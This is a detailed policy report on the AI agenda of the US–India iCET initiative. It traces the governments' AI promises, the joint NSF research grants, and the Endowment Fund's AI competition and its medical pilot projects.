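# The AI agenda of the US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)

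## What iCET was and what it promised on AI

The US–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) was a framework for the two countries to cooperate on technologies they considered strategic, including semiconductors, space, telecommunications, quantum technology and artificial intelligence. President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced it in Tokyo on 24 May 2022. Their national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Ajit Doval, led its first meeting in Washington on 31 January 2023 and held their last meeting under the iCET name in New Delhi on 6 January 2025. A successor called TRUST followed a month later.

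The two governments had different reasons for pursuing iCET. Chaudhuri and Bhandari (2024), in *The U.S.–India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)*, report that some in Washington judged the initiative by whether India could help the United States in its technological race with China, while New Delhi mainly wanted economic development and a manufacturing base. Both worked at Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, and took part in many iCET meetings, so their account is well informed but sympathetic to the initiative.

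AI was one of the smaller parts of the agenda. It consisted of joint research, a grant competition, access to computing, and cooperation on "trustworthy AI". This is the official phrase for AI that is safe, reliable, fair and accountable, though the iCET documents do not define it.

### A framework without an institution

According to the White House's *Readout of President Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Modi of India* (2022), the two countries' National Security Councils "spearheaded" iCET. Such councils advise a head of government and coordinate ministries rather than run research programmes. In the White House fact sheet on the first meeting, their role was to coordinate with ministries, departments and agencies, which would do the work with their counterparts.

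*What is the United States-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET)?* (Chaudhuri, 2023) describes iCET as eight to ten separate streams of cooperation, each with its own deals to be struck. Journalists in both countries kept asking what the deal was, and Chaudhuri replied that there was no single deal, unlike the US–India nuclear agreement of 2008. The two councils could convene people, but in his view they did not own the initiative.

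None of the fact sheets and joint statements on iCET creates a treaty obligation, a common fund or a secretariat. Officials from the two councils ran the initiative, with support from the State Department and India's Ministry of External Affairs. The closest it came to a permanent body was a "standing mechanism" for discussing regulatory barriers and the movement of skilled workers. Chaudhuri and Bhandari call the structure "purposefully non-institutional". They had once argued for deeper institutions, but by October 2024 they were unsure. They thought a secretariat might slow things down, but that without one the initiative depended on a few committed people who would eventually change jobs.

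Every AI promise therefore depended on other bodies' money or legal powers. Research grants had to come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Indian ministries, and easing exports of supercomputing technology required action by the US Congress. Even the research agreement signed at the first meeting depended on an Indian partner, the Department of Science and Technology (DST), that had no official on either government's published list of attendees. India's ambassador signed for India, according to the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Visit of National Security Advisor to Washington DC* (2023).

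The two governments planned to hold the second full iCET meeting in New Delhi later in 2023, but Sullivan and Doval did not hold it until 17 June 2024. Their deputy national security advisers held an interim review in December 2023.

AI's importance to iCET at the outset is not quite clear. The Business Standard's *Modi, Biden stress on 'strategic partnership based on trust' at Japan meet* listed it in May 2022 among the fields in which iCET would link government, universities and industry. Chaudhuri and Bhandari, who met officials from both sides that year, recall that the early discussions covered strategic technologies but not defence, AI or biotechnology. Both accounts can be true, since AI may have been announced as a field before anyone had worked out what to do in it.

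### The AI promises, 2023 to 2025

Outside defence, the two governments made thirteen promises on AI and the computing it needs, counting each part of a compound sentence as a separate promise.

| No. | Date | Promise in brief | Responsible body | Later documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 January 2023 | Joint research under a new NSF arrangement, with AI among the fields | NSF and Indian science agencies | Present until September 2024 |
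| 2 | 31 January 2023 | Common standards and benchmarks for trustworthy AI | None named | Not repeated |
| 3 | 31 January 2023 | Lower barriers to US exports of high-performance computing (HPC) technology and source code | US administration, with Congress | Repeated June 2023 and June 2024 |
| 4 | 22 June 2023 | $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies | US–India Science and Technology Endowment Fund | Present in June and September 2024 |
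| 5 | 22 June 2023 | Encourage public–private HPC facilities in India | None named | Not repeated |
| 6 | 22 June 2023 | Help an Indian computing centre join a US computing institute | US government | Membership welcomed June 2024 |
| 7 | 22 June 2023 | Collaboration on trustworthy and responsible AI, including generative AI | None named | Absent in 2024; partly back in January 2025 |
| 8 | 22 June 2023 | AI education and workforce initiatives | None named | Not repeated |
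| 9 | 22 June 2023 | Commercial opportunities in AI | None named | Not repeated as a promise |
| 10 | 22 June 2023 | Reduce discrimination and bias | None named | Not repeated |
| 11 | 22 June 2023 | US support for India as chair of the Global Partnership on AI | US government | Not repeated |
| 12 | 6 January 2025 | Framework for reciprocal AI investment and aligned technology protections | None named | Last iCET document |
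| 13 | 6 January 2025 | Cooperation on national-security uses of AI, and on safe, secure and trustworthy development | None named | Last iCET document |

The White House fact sheet of 31 January 2023 contains the first three. The one on standards is the two governments' most specific written statement about trustworthy AI, though it is still cautious. A standard is an agreed technical specification, and a benchmark is a common test for comparing systems. The governments said they would draw on "global efforts" already under way and coordinate on standards that many parties develop by consensus, keeping these in line with democratic values. They did not undertake to write any standards or benchmarks, and they set no date and chose no forum.

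India's Ministry of External Affairs published its own account of the same meeting, which does not mention AI. It covers quantum technology, semiconductors, defence manufacturing, space and telecommunications in some detail. Of the three American promises, it includes only the NSF arrangement, described as a way to expand research in critical and emerging technology generally, and a US assurance of help with export barriers in "a few critical areas".

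Most of the list dates from Modi's state visit to Washington five months later. The AI agenda takes up paragraphs 7 to 9 of the White House's *Joint Statement from the United States and India* (2023), a much longer text on the whole relationship. In paragraph 7 the leaders welcomed the $2 million grant programme, and Biden repeated the promise to work with Congress on exports of HPC systems (supercomputers and large clusters of processors), some of which are under US export controls. The United States also offered its "best efforts" to bring India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) into the Accelerated Data Analytics and Computing Institute, which the governments later described as a multilateral mechanism for exchanging information.

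In paragraph 8, on research funding, the leaders welcomed 35 joint projects of the NSF and the DST, a further arrangement between the two agencies, and new funding from the NSF and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The paragraph does not use the term "artificial intelligence". The fields it names include computer and information science, cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls), cybersecurity and semiconductors, so how much of this research counts as AI depends on the individual projects.

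Paragraph 9 addresses AI as a policy question. Biden and Modi acknowledged its "profound opportunities and significant risks". They committed to collaborate on trustworthy and responsible AI, support education and workforce initiatives, promote commercial opportunities, and act against discrimination and bias. The paragraph is the first to mention generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The United States also backed India as chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group.

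The same paragraph applauds Google's $10 billion India Digitization Fund and its work on models for more than 100 Indian languages. These were Google's plans, not commitments by either government. In a companion fact sheet, the White House added two US National Cancer Institute grants for AI tools in pathology and radiotherapy, but listed them under global health instead of in the technology section.

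By then the governments had already replaced the specific promise on AI standards with a broader and vaguer one, "trustworthy and responsible AI". Paragraphs 7 to 9 contain nothing about common standards or benchmarks for AI, and a year later the broader promise had disappeared too.

The governments issued one joint text for the second iCET meeting, on 17 June 2024. The White House's *The United States and India Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024) and India's Ministry of External Affairs' *India and the United States Continue to Chart an Ambitious Course* (2024) are nearly identical apart from which country is named first. The section on quantum technology, AI and HPC has four items. Two concern quantum technology and related fields. In the third, the governments look forward to the winners of the Endowment Fund's competition, and in the fourth they welcome C-DAC's membership of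 the American institute and repeat the promise on HPC exports. Elsewhere in the text they announced a first group of NSF–DST grants, with machine learning among the subjects. The word "trustworthy" does not appear. The only remaining language of that kind is a general sentence in the introduction about technology that respects democratic values and human rights.

Neither government explained the omission, but it was probably deliberate. An official who negotiated these texts told Chaudhuri and Bhandari that they consist of "hard-won words", because anything in a fact sheet becomes a point of policy. The most likely reason for the omission is that officials had little to report. By October 2024, the two researchers had seen "not much" happen on AI apart from Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials meet experts and company representatives without negotiating commitments.

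Biden and Modi came close to admitting as much that September. In the White House's *The United States and India Continue to Expand Comprehensive and Global Strategic Partnership* (2024), they applauded iCET's success in space, semiconductors and telecommunications, but put AI in a second group of fields, where they wanted more regular contact "to improve the momentum of collaboration". The AI entries that follow are mostly awards under promises 1 and 4, along with IBM's agreements with the Indian government to run the company's watsonx AI platform on the Indian supercomputer Airawat.

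Sullivan flew to New Delhi in the last weeks of the Biden administration for what his office called a "capstone meeting". The closing document, the White House's *The United States and India Committed to Strengthening Strategic Technology Partnership* (2025), contains two AI promises of a new kind. One is a framework between the governments for reciprocal investment in AI and for "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology", meaning controls on where the technology goes. The other concerns AI for national security and follows a US presidential memorandum on that subject from late 2024. This second item again uses the word "trustworthy" but omits the earlier standards and benchmarks. The document does not mention NSF research, the Endowment Fund or HPC exports.

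Promises lasted longer if an agency was responsible for them. Of the eleven made in 2023, five had an identifiable responsible body, and four of those came up again in 2024. None of the other six did. The closest any of them came was a US trade mission to five Indian cities in February 2024, which included AI among its subjects and touched on promises 8 and 9.

iCET's defence work on AI included a military dialogue and a jointly developed product. When the governments announced iCET, they promised a military dialogue on AI within the year, and the leaders welcomed its launch in June 2023. Experts from both countries also exchanged views on AI at a wider defence dialogue at the Pentagon in May 2024. In 2023 the US Space Force signed a research agreement with the Indian start-up 114ai, which was to work with the American drone maker General Atomics. The White House fact sheet of June 2024 records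 the launch of their jointly developed AI product for "situational awareness", which supports commanders who direct forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It mentions no buyer or military user. The same entry reappeared word for word in January 2025, including the misspelling "Multi-Doman".

### Two tests for the promises

Such repetition makes fact sheets a poor measure of progress. Sixteen months after a quantum workshop in September 2023, a fact sheet still listed it under "initiating new cooperation". Chaudhuri and Bhandari, who used the fact sheets to measure progress, concede that governments have political reasons to "pad" them, though they found nothing false in them. The first test is therefore whether a promise led to a concrete result that an outsider can check, such as a grant paid, a standard published, a rule changed or a system in use, and not just to an announcement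 or a meeting.

The second test is whether the activity began after iCET was announced. Chaudhuri and Bhandari do not apply this test. They count older projects as iCET outcomes because officials told them in 2022 that the initiative was meant to revive stalled projects as well as start new ones, and because they think it is almost impossible to establish who deserves credit for a given deal. Their argument is fair for a jet-engine agreement stuck in export licensing, where pressure from two security councils could make a difference.

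The case for crediting iCET is weaker for research grants, which agencies were already awarding. The White House readout of May 2022 describes US plans to join six Indian Technology Innovation Hubs and support at least 25 joint projects that year, in areas such as AI and data science. The NSF and the DST were then to "deepen this cooperation" through iCET, so some of the AI research was planned before iCET first met. iCET therefore cannot have created those plans, and even work that began after iCET was not necessarily caused by it.

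The test needs a fixed launch date, but official texts give different ones. The joint fact sheet of June 2024 puts the launch in January 2023, while the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2025) gives 24 May 2022. This report uses the earlier date, which favours iCET because it lets more activities count as new.

### The change of name

Chaudhuri and Bhandari predicted in October 2024 that a Trump administration might rebrand or redesign iCET because people associated it closely with Biden. President Donald Trump received Modi in Washington on 13 February 2025, and the two leaders launched COMPACT, a broader programme for military, commercial and technological ties (India Shipping News, *US-India Joint Leaders Statement*, 2025). That month the governments also announced TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"), which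 took over iCET's areas of work.

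## Joint research through the NSF and Indian science ministries

Joint research was the first AI promise the two governments made under iCET, and it led to more grants than any other. The NSF signed an implementation arrangement with India at the White House during the first iCET meeting, with the DST as its partner. In such an arrangement, two funding agencies agree on how researchers submit joint proposals, who reviews them and who pays. The NSF signed a similar one with MeitY in May 2023. Neither arrangement came with new American money, and AI was only one of the subjects researchers could propose.

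### The 35 projects of 2022

The 35 joint projects that Biden and Modi welcomed in June 2023 were already ten months old. They came from a scheme that the NSF and the DST had begun before iCET existed.

In February 2022 the NSF invited American researchers who held its grants to request extra funding for work with an Indian partner, under *Supplemental Funding Requests to Conduct US-India Collaborative Research* (NSF 22-040). The supplement lasted up to a year and was worth up to 20% of the original grant, with a maximum of $100,000. The Indian partner applied separately to one of six Technology Innovation Hubs, research centres that the DST finances at institutes such as the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi.

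Purdue University's *Proposal from Prof. Philip E. Paré selected for US-India Collaborative Research Program* (2022) describes the competition as tough because both the NSF and the Indian reviewers had to approve each project.

Many American researchers did not yet have an Indian partner. The Indo-US Science and Technology Forum (IUSSTF), a body in New Delhi that both governments support, helped them find one through its US–India AI initiative, launched in 2021. IUSSTF's *Building Collaborations* offered 50 places at an online workshop in March 2022, held with NSF support, where the Americans could meet staff from the six hubs. The workshop covered edge computing, control systems and connected devices as well as AI. Researchers from nine NSF programmes could take part, including Robust Intelligence, the NSF's main programme for AI research.

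The NSF asked for applications by 25 April 2022, a month before Biden and Modi announced iCET, and named the winners that August. NSF's *Facilitating US-India bilateral research collaborations* puts the American supplements at $2.8 million, for projects in "areas like artificial intelligence, data science and edge computing". Nextgov's *National Science Foundation Facilitates US-India Tech Research Collaboration* (2022) gives the same figure.

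The NSF did not give the number of projects in that announcement, but a DST adviser put it at 35 in *Experts discussed best plans for Indo-US joint research projects to be implemented*, DST's account of the kick-off workshop at IIT Delhi on 8 and 9 August 2022. DST reported the same number in its *Monthly Summary to the Cabinet for the month of August, 2022* (2022). When the NSF signed the new arrangement in January 2023, it referred to 35 awards from "last August" involving the hubs, which are clearly the same awards. The American supplements averaged $80,000.

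India Education Diary's *IIT Delhi's Technology Innovation Hub IHFC Gets 12 Projects* puts the joint budget at 460 million rupees, or about $6 million. That would make the Indian share roughly $3.2 million and the average combined funding per project about $170,000. Twelve of the 35 projects went to IIT Delhi's hub, which specialises in robots that work alongside people.

The leaders were almost certainly welcoming these same projects, judging by later statements from Sethuraman Panchanathan, then director of the NSF. In August 2023 he told an audience in New Delhi that the NSF had launched 35 projects with the DST in the past year. In an interview with the Press Trust of India, published in Rediff's *India-US Joint Science && Tech Projects* (2024), he said the 35 projects dated from 2022 and linked them to the six hubs.

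The supplements mostly paid for additions to research already under way. A team at Columbia University received $100,000 to work on traffic signals with IIT Roorkee and the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, according to Columbia University's *WiMNet lab takes part in a US-India project supported by the NSF*. The researchers planned to build a digital twin of New York traffic, a simulation that tracks the real traffic using its data. They would then adapt it to Indian roads using machine learning and data from a test site in Mohali, Punjab.

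The Purdue University project, with IIT Kharagpur, aimed to estimate how an epidemic spreads when test results are scarce. It also funded exchange visits by Philip Paré, who led the American side, and by students from both universities. Its methods came from game theory and the mathematics of dynamical systems, and calling it AI would be a stretch, so the 35 projects cannot all count as AI research. All 35 began after iCET was announced, but the NSF had issued its call three months earlier and its target date for applications had passed by then, so iCET at most gave the governments a reason to continue.

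### One proposal, one review

The 2023 arrangement did change how the two countries chose projects. It replaced the two applications with one. The NSF set out the procedure for joint work with the DST in a call for proposals, NSF 23-114, with a target date of 15 August 2023:

1. The American and Indian researchers wrote a single proposal, with a separate budget for each side.
2. The Americans submitted it to the NSF, and the Indians sent a copy to the DST within a week.
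3. The DST checked that the Indian researchers were eligible and had a proper role in the project.
4. The NSF, as coordinating agency, picked the expert reviewers and ran the review. DST officials could watch the discussions and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but they did not run a parallel review.
5. If the proposal succeeded, the NSF intended to pay the Americans and the DST intended to pay the Indians.

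This removed the risk in the 2022 scheme that reviewers in one country would approve a project and those in the other would reject it. In exchange, the Indian side gave up most of its influence over which projects the reviewers recommended. It kept control of its own money, since the agencies only stated an intention to fund the recommended projects.

The NSF used almost the same procedure in its call with MeitY, NSF 23-139, which Panchanathan and the ministry's top official announced on 21 August 2023. This call differed mainly in favouring applied work, such as prototypes and field trials. Successful teams also had to sign an intellectual property agreement before receiving a grant, and the NSF reminded them that they were responsible for complying with export controls.

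The NSF wrote in both calls that there were "no separate NSF funds available for this effort". A joint proposal had to compete with the other proposals in the same NSF programme, most of which had no Indian partner. In the main computing programmes, the American team could apply only in the small-project class. A joint proposal also counted towards the limit on a researcher's applications to a programme.

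American researchers therefore had little financial reason to look for an Indian partner, who brought Indian money and perhaps data or a test site, but no extra money from the NSF. The American half of these grants also did not clearly add to total research funding, because the NSF would presumably have spent the same money on other computing research. One advantage of the rule was that joint projects had to beat ordinary American proposals to win funding.

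### Where AI fitted

The DST call covered "all aspects" of computing and communications, along with cybersecurity and cyber-physical systems. The NSF's general description of those fields does not mention AI, but AI researchers could apply through the NSF's normal programmes. A copy of the DST's version of the call on the website iLovePhD lists Robust Intelligence.

AI was less prominent in the MeitY call. The NSF and the ministry named five fields: semiconductors, next-generation communications, cybersecurity, green technology and intelligent transport. The NSF division that runs the Robust Intelligence program took part, so an AI project could probably qualify if it served one of these fields, but research on AI itself did not clearly fit.

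The workshop that MeitY held for applicants in New Delhi on 2 and 3 November 2023 had the same priorities. It included sessions on all five fields and on quantum technology, which was not one of them, but none on AI. The talks closest to AI were on synthetic data for communications networks and on combining sensor data from autonomous cars. The omission of AI is odd, since MeitY is responsible for India's AI policy. Neither agency explained the choice.

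### The grants that followed

The first grants under the NSF–DST arrangement came at the second iCET meeting in June 2024, seventeen months after the signing. The NSF reported that the two agencies had committed nearly $5 million to joint projects on subjects including machine learning, self-driving vehicles and new telecommunications networks. The White House fact sheet of September 2024 puts the total at more than $5 million for eleven awards, or about $450,000 per project for both countries combined.

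The MeitY call also led to grants. In February 2024 Panchanathan told Rediff that the agencies were in the "final stages" of choosing projects, and the September fact sheet lists twelve awards worth nearly $10 million. The fields it gives for these awards come from the call and do not include AI. MeitY's arrangement was therefore the larger of the two by funding, but it contributed less identifiable AI research.

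The individual projects are harder to identify. The DST publishes the results of its joint calls with other countries, including Japan, Germany, Israel and South Korea, but its list has no entry for the NSF call. Without a published list of project titles, nobody can say with confidence how much of the $5 million went to AI.

One project that certainly used AI is GameSignAI, which aims to help deaf children learn sign language. Four researchers at the Goa campus of the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) Pilani are working on it with Thad Starner of the Georgia Institute of Technology. Joshi explains in *Received the DST-NSF Grant for the 'GameSignAI' Project* that deaf children born to hearing parents often miss out on language early in life. To address this, the team is working on two educational games, CopyCat and PopSignAI, in which software recognises the signs a child makes.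 The games are meant to work in both American and Indian Sign Language.

An NSF award summary on the grants website FindGrants, which closely matches GameSignAI but does not name it, describes the technical work in more detail. The researchers plan to record people using both sign languages, from fingerspelling to whole phrases, and train recognition models on the recordings. The models must handle children's hesitant or incorrect signing and be small enough to run on a phone or tablet. The team also plans to test whether the games improve children's language, and to release the software and data so others can adapt them to more sign languages.

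The award is listed at up to $550,000 and probably ends on 30 April 2027, the date shown. Its title in BITS Pilani's project list begins "HCC Small NSF-DST", which places it in the small-project class of the NSF's human-centred computing programme. It therefore went through the ordinary competition that the call described.

GameSignAI is a good example of what the arrangement could do, because India has many sign-language users and little software for them, and the American partner had already developed the games. It is also ordinary academic research that does not depend on the strategic concerns that led two national security councils to set up iCET.

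### How large the programme was

The NSF was already spending far more on work with India than these grants were worth. When it signed the arrangement, it reported spending more than $146 million on such collaboration over the previous five years, or about $29 million a year. Panchanathan later cited nearly $150 million and over 200 projects.

| Programme | Projects | Funding | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
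| NSF collaboration with India, all fields, five years to January 2023 | Over 200 (count from August 2023) | Over $146 million, NSF only | Not broken down |
| Supplements with Indian hubs, August 2022 | 35 | About $6 million, including $2.8 million from the NSF | One of several areas |
| NSF–DST arrangement, June 2024 | 11 | About $5 million, both countries | Machine learning among the areas |
| NSF–MeitY arrangement, by September 2024 | 12 | Nearly $10 million, both countries | Not a named field |

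The 2022 supplements equal about 2% of the $146 million. The two arrangements together produced about $15 million in grants, only part of which went to AI. Even if the NSF had paid the full $15 million, that would equal about six months of its earlier spending on work with India.

Panchanathan described the $150 million as money invested "in India", which is misleading because the NSF normally pays the American side of a joint project. Under the 2022 rules, for example, researchers could not spend NSF supplements on their Indian collaborators.

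### After iCET

After the first computing grants, the NSF–DST arrangement continued in materials science. The DST invited proposals in December 2024, according to *DMREF* (2024), a copy of the call on a science-funding blog. The DST offered each Indian team up to 20 million rupees, then about $235,000, for up to four years. Data scientists could also take part.

The NSF has since archived both the DST and MeitY calls, without giving a date or a reason. This is weak evidence that anyone cancelled the cooperation, because calls of this type stay open until the NSF archives them. The NSF has also archived its parallel call with India's Department of Biotechnology and the call for a farming programme that went on to award grants. Budget cuts at the NSF could still reduce the number of joint projects, since neither computing call had dedicated funding.

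Trump and Modi announced a new research partnership alongside TRUST at their meeting in February 2025. BioSpectrum India's *US and India announce partnership to strengthen emerging technologies* (2025) reported that the partnership links the NSF with the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, which India had recently set up to fund research. *ANRF, US National Science Foundation tie up to foster India* (2025) lists its fields as semiconductors, machine learning and intelligent transport, all of which were already part of the NSF's work with the DST or MeitY. The leaders did not announce a budget or a number of projects. The partnership kept joint AI research on the agenda under a new name, but only as an agreement to cooperate that did not yet include grants.

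The largest research promise of the iCET period was the US–India Global Challenges Institute. It began with an agreement of 7 September 2023 between the council of the IITs and the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities. AI was one of several fields planned for it. In September 2024 the US and Indian governments said they intended to raise more than $90 million for the institute over five years, six times the value of all the NSF–DST and NSF–MeitY grants.

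IIT Hyderabad's *Indo-US Initiative for Critical and Emerging Technologies* consists almost entirely of plans for the institute, which is to be an "intellectual hub", share information and help researchers find partners and funding. It lists no grant, project or budget. An intention to raise $90 million is much weaker than an award, and no concrete AI result makes up for that.

The clearest example of joint AI research between the two countries is AI-ENGAGE, which falls outside iCET. It is a farming programme of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). The NSF chose six projects and is paying their American researchers $2.4 million, while the other countries contribute $4 million. Each project has an American and an Indian team, and five of the six involve all four countries. In one project, researchers led by Iowa State University are building a phone app and chatbot to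 help farmers identify pests and crop diseases. In another, a Purdue-led group is developing flying and ground robots to detect disease in apple orchards.

The procedure resembled that of the iCET calls. Under NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Joint Proposals under the Quad AI-ENGAGE Collaborative Research*, the NSF again coordinates, and the partner agencies observe the review without running their own. The Indian Council of Agricultural Research pays the Indian teams. The important difference was that AI-ENGAGE proposals competed only with one another, for five to seven planned awards. Each American team could request up to $400,000. Proposals were due on 22 January 2025, two weeks after the last iCET meeting.

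## The Endowment Fund's AI and quantum competition

The Endowment Fund ran the $2 million grant programme that Biden and Modi welcomed in June 2023. The fund, formally the United States–India Science and Technology Endowment Fund (USISTEF), helps joint American and Indian teams bring inventions to market. Unlike the NSF grants, which paid for academic research, the programme sought teams that could turn existing technology into a product. Eleven AI projects won grants worth about $1.3 million in total.

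### An older fund with its own money

The two governments signed the fund's founding agreement in New Delhi on 20 July 2009, and it took effect the same day, according to Harvard Dataverse's *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Concerning the Agreement with India*. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, and S. M. Krishna, then India's external affairs minister, set up a board to oversee the fund. An endowment is money invested so that the returns can pay for grants over many years. In principle, the fund therefore did not need a new budget for each competition.

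The board has an Indian and an American co-chair. When it approved the AI grants, they were the DST's head of international cooperation and an economic official at the US embassy in New Delhi. IUSSTF, which helped American researchers find Indian partners in 2022, is the fund's secretariat. It screens applications, organises reviews and handles the grants.

Unlike iCET, the Endowment Fund had a board, a staff and capital, which is probably why it could open the competition within three weeks of the leaders' statement.

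The fund's age also makes it harder to judge how much credit iCET deserves. The Tribune's *11 Artificial Intelligence, 6 quantum projects get $2 million in research grants* notes that the fund had supported joint commercial projects since 2009. It might well have held a competition in 2023 without iCET, though most likely on a different theme.

### Who could apply

India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, and the US ambassador, Eric Garcetti, launched the competition "Quantum Technologies and Artificial Intelligence for Transforming Lives" in New Delhi on 12 July 2023. The fund wanted teams with complementary skills and partners in both countries, according to USISTEF's *Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). At least one partner had to be an "entrepreneurial entity", which usually meant a company. Universities and government bodies could take part, but applicants needed a business plan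 and evidence that the idea could work commercially.

IUSSTF's *Shaping the Future of AI, Quantum and Space Collaborations* (2025) sets out different entry requirements for the two technologies. A quantum team could start from a proof of concept, while an AI team needed a prototype that had already worked in a laboratory. The AI grant was to help the team deploy and sell its system. The suggested fields for AI were healthcare, agriculture, cybersecurity, education, finance, transport, earth sciences and water management.

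The fund also invited proposals for "trustworthy and explainable AI systems" that were fair, transparent and safe. Users of an explainable system can find out why it reached a particular result. The call was one of the few cases in which the official language on trustworthy AI reached people building AI systems. It is unclear how much difference this language made, because IUSSTF describes technical and financial reviews but no separate check for safety or fairness.

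### The money and its conditions

Each team could receive up to 10 million rupees (about $120,000) over a maximum of two years. The partners had to share this sum, whereas under the NSF arrangements each government paid its own researchers.

The grant conditions were probably close to those for the fund's next competition, set out in USISTEF's *Terms and Conditions of the Grant*. The money is a grant, not a loan or an investment. The financial clauses do not require matching funds or a share of later sales, though a team must return any unspent money. The fund pays in instalments as the team reaches agreed milestones, and generally holds back 10% until the project is finished.

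Before they receive the first instalment, the partners must sign an agreement on who owns and may license any new inventions. They must also launch any resulting product jointly under the fund's name. If the partners fall out or the project looks likely to fail, the fund can close it, demand the outstanding money and take back equipment bought with the grant.

The fund sets every budget in rupees and does not add money if the exchange rate moves. A team can use its contingency budget to cover any resulting loss, but an American partner with costs in dollars still carries some risk that its Indian colleagues do not.

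### How the fund chose the winners

The fund extended its original deadline of 31 August 2023 to 20 September. By then IUSSTF had received 196 applications, 153 for AI and 43 for quantum technology. Selection then went through five stages:

1. IUSSTF screened the applications and sent them to American and Indian experts.
2. The experts shortlisted 35 AI teams and 14 quantum teams.
3. The shortlisted teams presented their plans to a joint panel, over four days for AI and two for quantum technology. They had to explain what was new, what each partner would do and why the work needed both countries.
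4. The panel recommended 11 AI projects and 6 quantum projects. A separate committee then examined the finances, legal position and operations of all 17.
5. The Endowment Fund's board approved all 17 by consensus.

Neither the financial check nor the board eliminated anyone, so the experts effectively chose the winners. About 7% of AI applicants won, compared with 14% of quantum applicants. Seventeen grants at the maximum amount would total 170 million rupees, almost exactly the $2 million the leaders had announced, so the panel may simply have recommended as many projects as the fund could afford.

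Singh and Garcetti honoured the winners in New Delhi on 10 October 2024, fifteen months after launching the competition. The Tribune puts the grants at nearly $120,000 each and just over $2 million in total. The 11 AI projects account for about $1.3 million of this. One quantum project, on sensors for mapping what lies underground, also uses machine learning to interpret the readings.

### The AI projects

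| Aim | Indian lead partner | American lead partner |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for and treat oral cancer | Innovative Cancer Care and Rehabilitation, Faridabad | Photodynamic Solutions, Boston |
| Predict air quality street by street | Personal Air Quality Systems, Bengaluru | University of Maryland, Baltimore County |
| Detect possible seizures with a portable brain-wave recorder | Mocxa Health, Bengaluru | AdventHealth, Orlando |
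| Screen for lung disease and follow up patients | Qure.ai, Mumbai | University of Michigan |
| Identify microbes in wounds and in drug manufacturing | Adiuvo Diagnostics, Chennai | University of California, Davis |
| Find and predict mosquito breeding sites | Sparrow Analytics, Panchkula | TrakItNow, Columbia |
| Detect lung disease from sound | Docturnal, Secunderabad | Webmagnat, Austin |
| Detect pneumonia with a pocket scanner that analyses sound | Rajesh Laboratories, Bengaluru | Elate Health Partners, Plano |
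| Explain AI decisions about images in brain-cancer care | Saveetha Engineering College, Chennai | PMX, Palatine |
| Help surgeons find breast tumours too small to feel | IIT Kharagpur | Georgia Institute of Technology |
| Transport live fish | Shuvoneel RAS System, Pune | Paramount Software Solutions, Alpharetta |

Eight of the eleven projects are medical, and three of those deal with cancer. None of the eleven is about cybersecurity, education or finance, although the fund had invited proposals on all three. The brain-cancer project is the only one with "explainable" in its title. The fish project's title does not mention AI.

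Nine of the Indian lead partners are companies, which fits the fund's commercial purpose. The breast-cancer project and two of the quantum projects are exceptions, with universities as lead partners on both sides. These teams may have met the requirement for an entrepreneurial partner through a company that IUSSTF does not list.

Like GameSignAI, most of these projects have little to do with strategic competition. Their main advantage is access to Indian patients and health workers, combined with American expertise in imaging or AI.

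### What $120,000 can pay for

A grant of this size comes to about $60,000 a year for two organisations. That might pay for a few engineers or field workers in India and some equipment, but it would not cover one experienced American engineer for the full two years. The average NSF–DST grant was nearly four times as large.

The underground-mapping project shows how little a grant covers. Its American partner, Dirac Labs, is developing two quantum sensors, one for magnetic fields and one for gravity. The grant pays for work on the magnetic sensor, which already existed as a prototype. IUSSTF states that the company does not plan to build the gravity sensor under the current grant, even though the project is called "Quantum sensors for gravimetry".

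Personal Air Quality Systems, the company behind the air-quality project, plans to raise $4 million, over thirty times its grant, to finish its models and expand. It already had several patents and sensors in 23 Indian cities. With the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, it wants to combine readings from those sensors with satellite images, weather and traffic data to predict pollution between the sensors. In January 2025 the company was still working on preliminary models. It hoped to patent the prediction system, sell forecasts to businesses and give researchers and charities free access.

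For companies like these, the grant can pay for a trial or an extra feature and perhaps help attract investors. It is too small to take most medical devices from laboratory prototype to market, which usually requires clinical trials and a regulator's approval.

### Results so far

IUSSTF's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026) describes progress in two of the eleven AI projects. IUSSTF manages the grants and has an interest in showing that they worked, so its figures warrant some caution.

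The lung project is the better documented of the two. Qure.ai makes qXR, software that examines chest X-rays for more than 30 kinds of abnormality, including signs of tuberculosis and possible lung cancer. The team used it in Nuh, a district of Haryana with a high rate of tuberculosis and few specialists. It installed a portable X-ray machine, adapted the software to work offline, and trained local staff. A second program, qTrack, helped them make sure patients attended further tests and treatment.

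The team screened about 500 people at high risk in ten outreach camps. Nearly half had a relevant abnormality. The software flagged 82 people as possible tuberculosis cases. Health workers tested 51 people, confirmed the disease in 11, and connected all 11 with care. Another 100 people had lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer, though the team classed most of these as low risk.

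These are real benefits to patients, but they do not show how well the software works. In early checks, qXR agreed with radiologists 78% of the time. IUSSTF does not give separate figures for missed disease and false alarms, which matter more in screening than overall agreement. It also reports that 22% fewer patients dropped out when staff used qTrack, but does not describe the comparison group. About 30 of the people whom the software flagged for tuberculosis were apparently never tested.

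The pilot's portable X-ray machine broke down after continuous outdoor use, so the team had to move screening into health centres for a time. A higher proportion of the people screened there had disease, which led the team to reconsider where to use the equipment. The team plans to screen 3,000 people and publish its findings.

In the oral cancer project, Innovative Cancer Care and Rehabilitation is working with Photodynamic Solutions on a portable system for clinics without specialists. A small camera photographs the inside of the mouth under white light and light that makes tissue glow. Software then sorts suspicious patches by risk, which is meant to let health workers act without waiting for a biopsy. Patients can get help to stop smoking or chewing tobacco, and can be treated with light instead of surgery.

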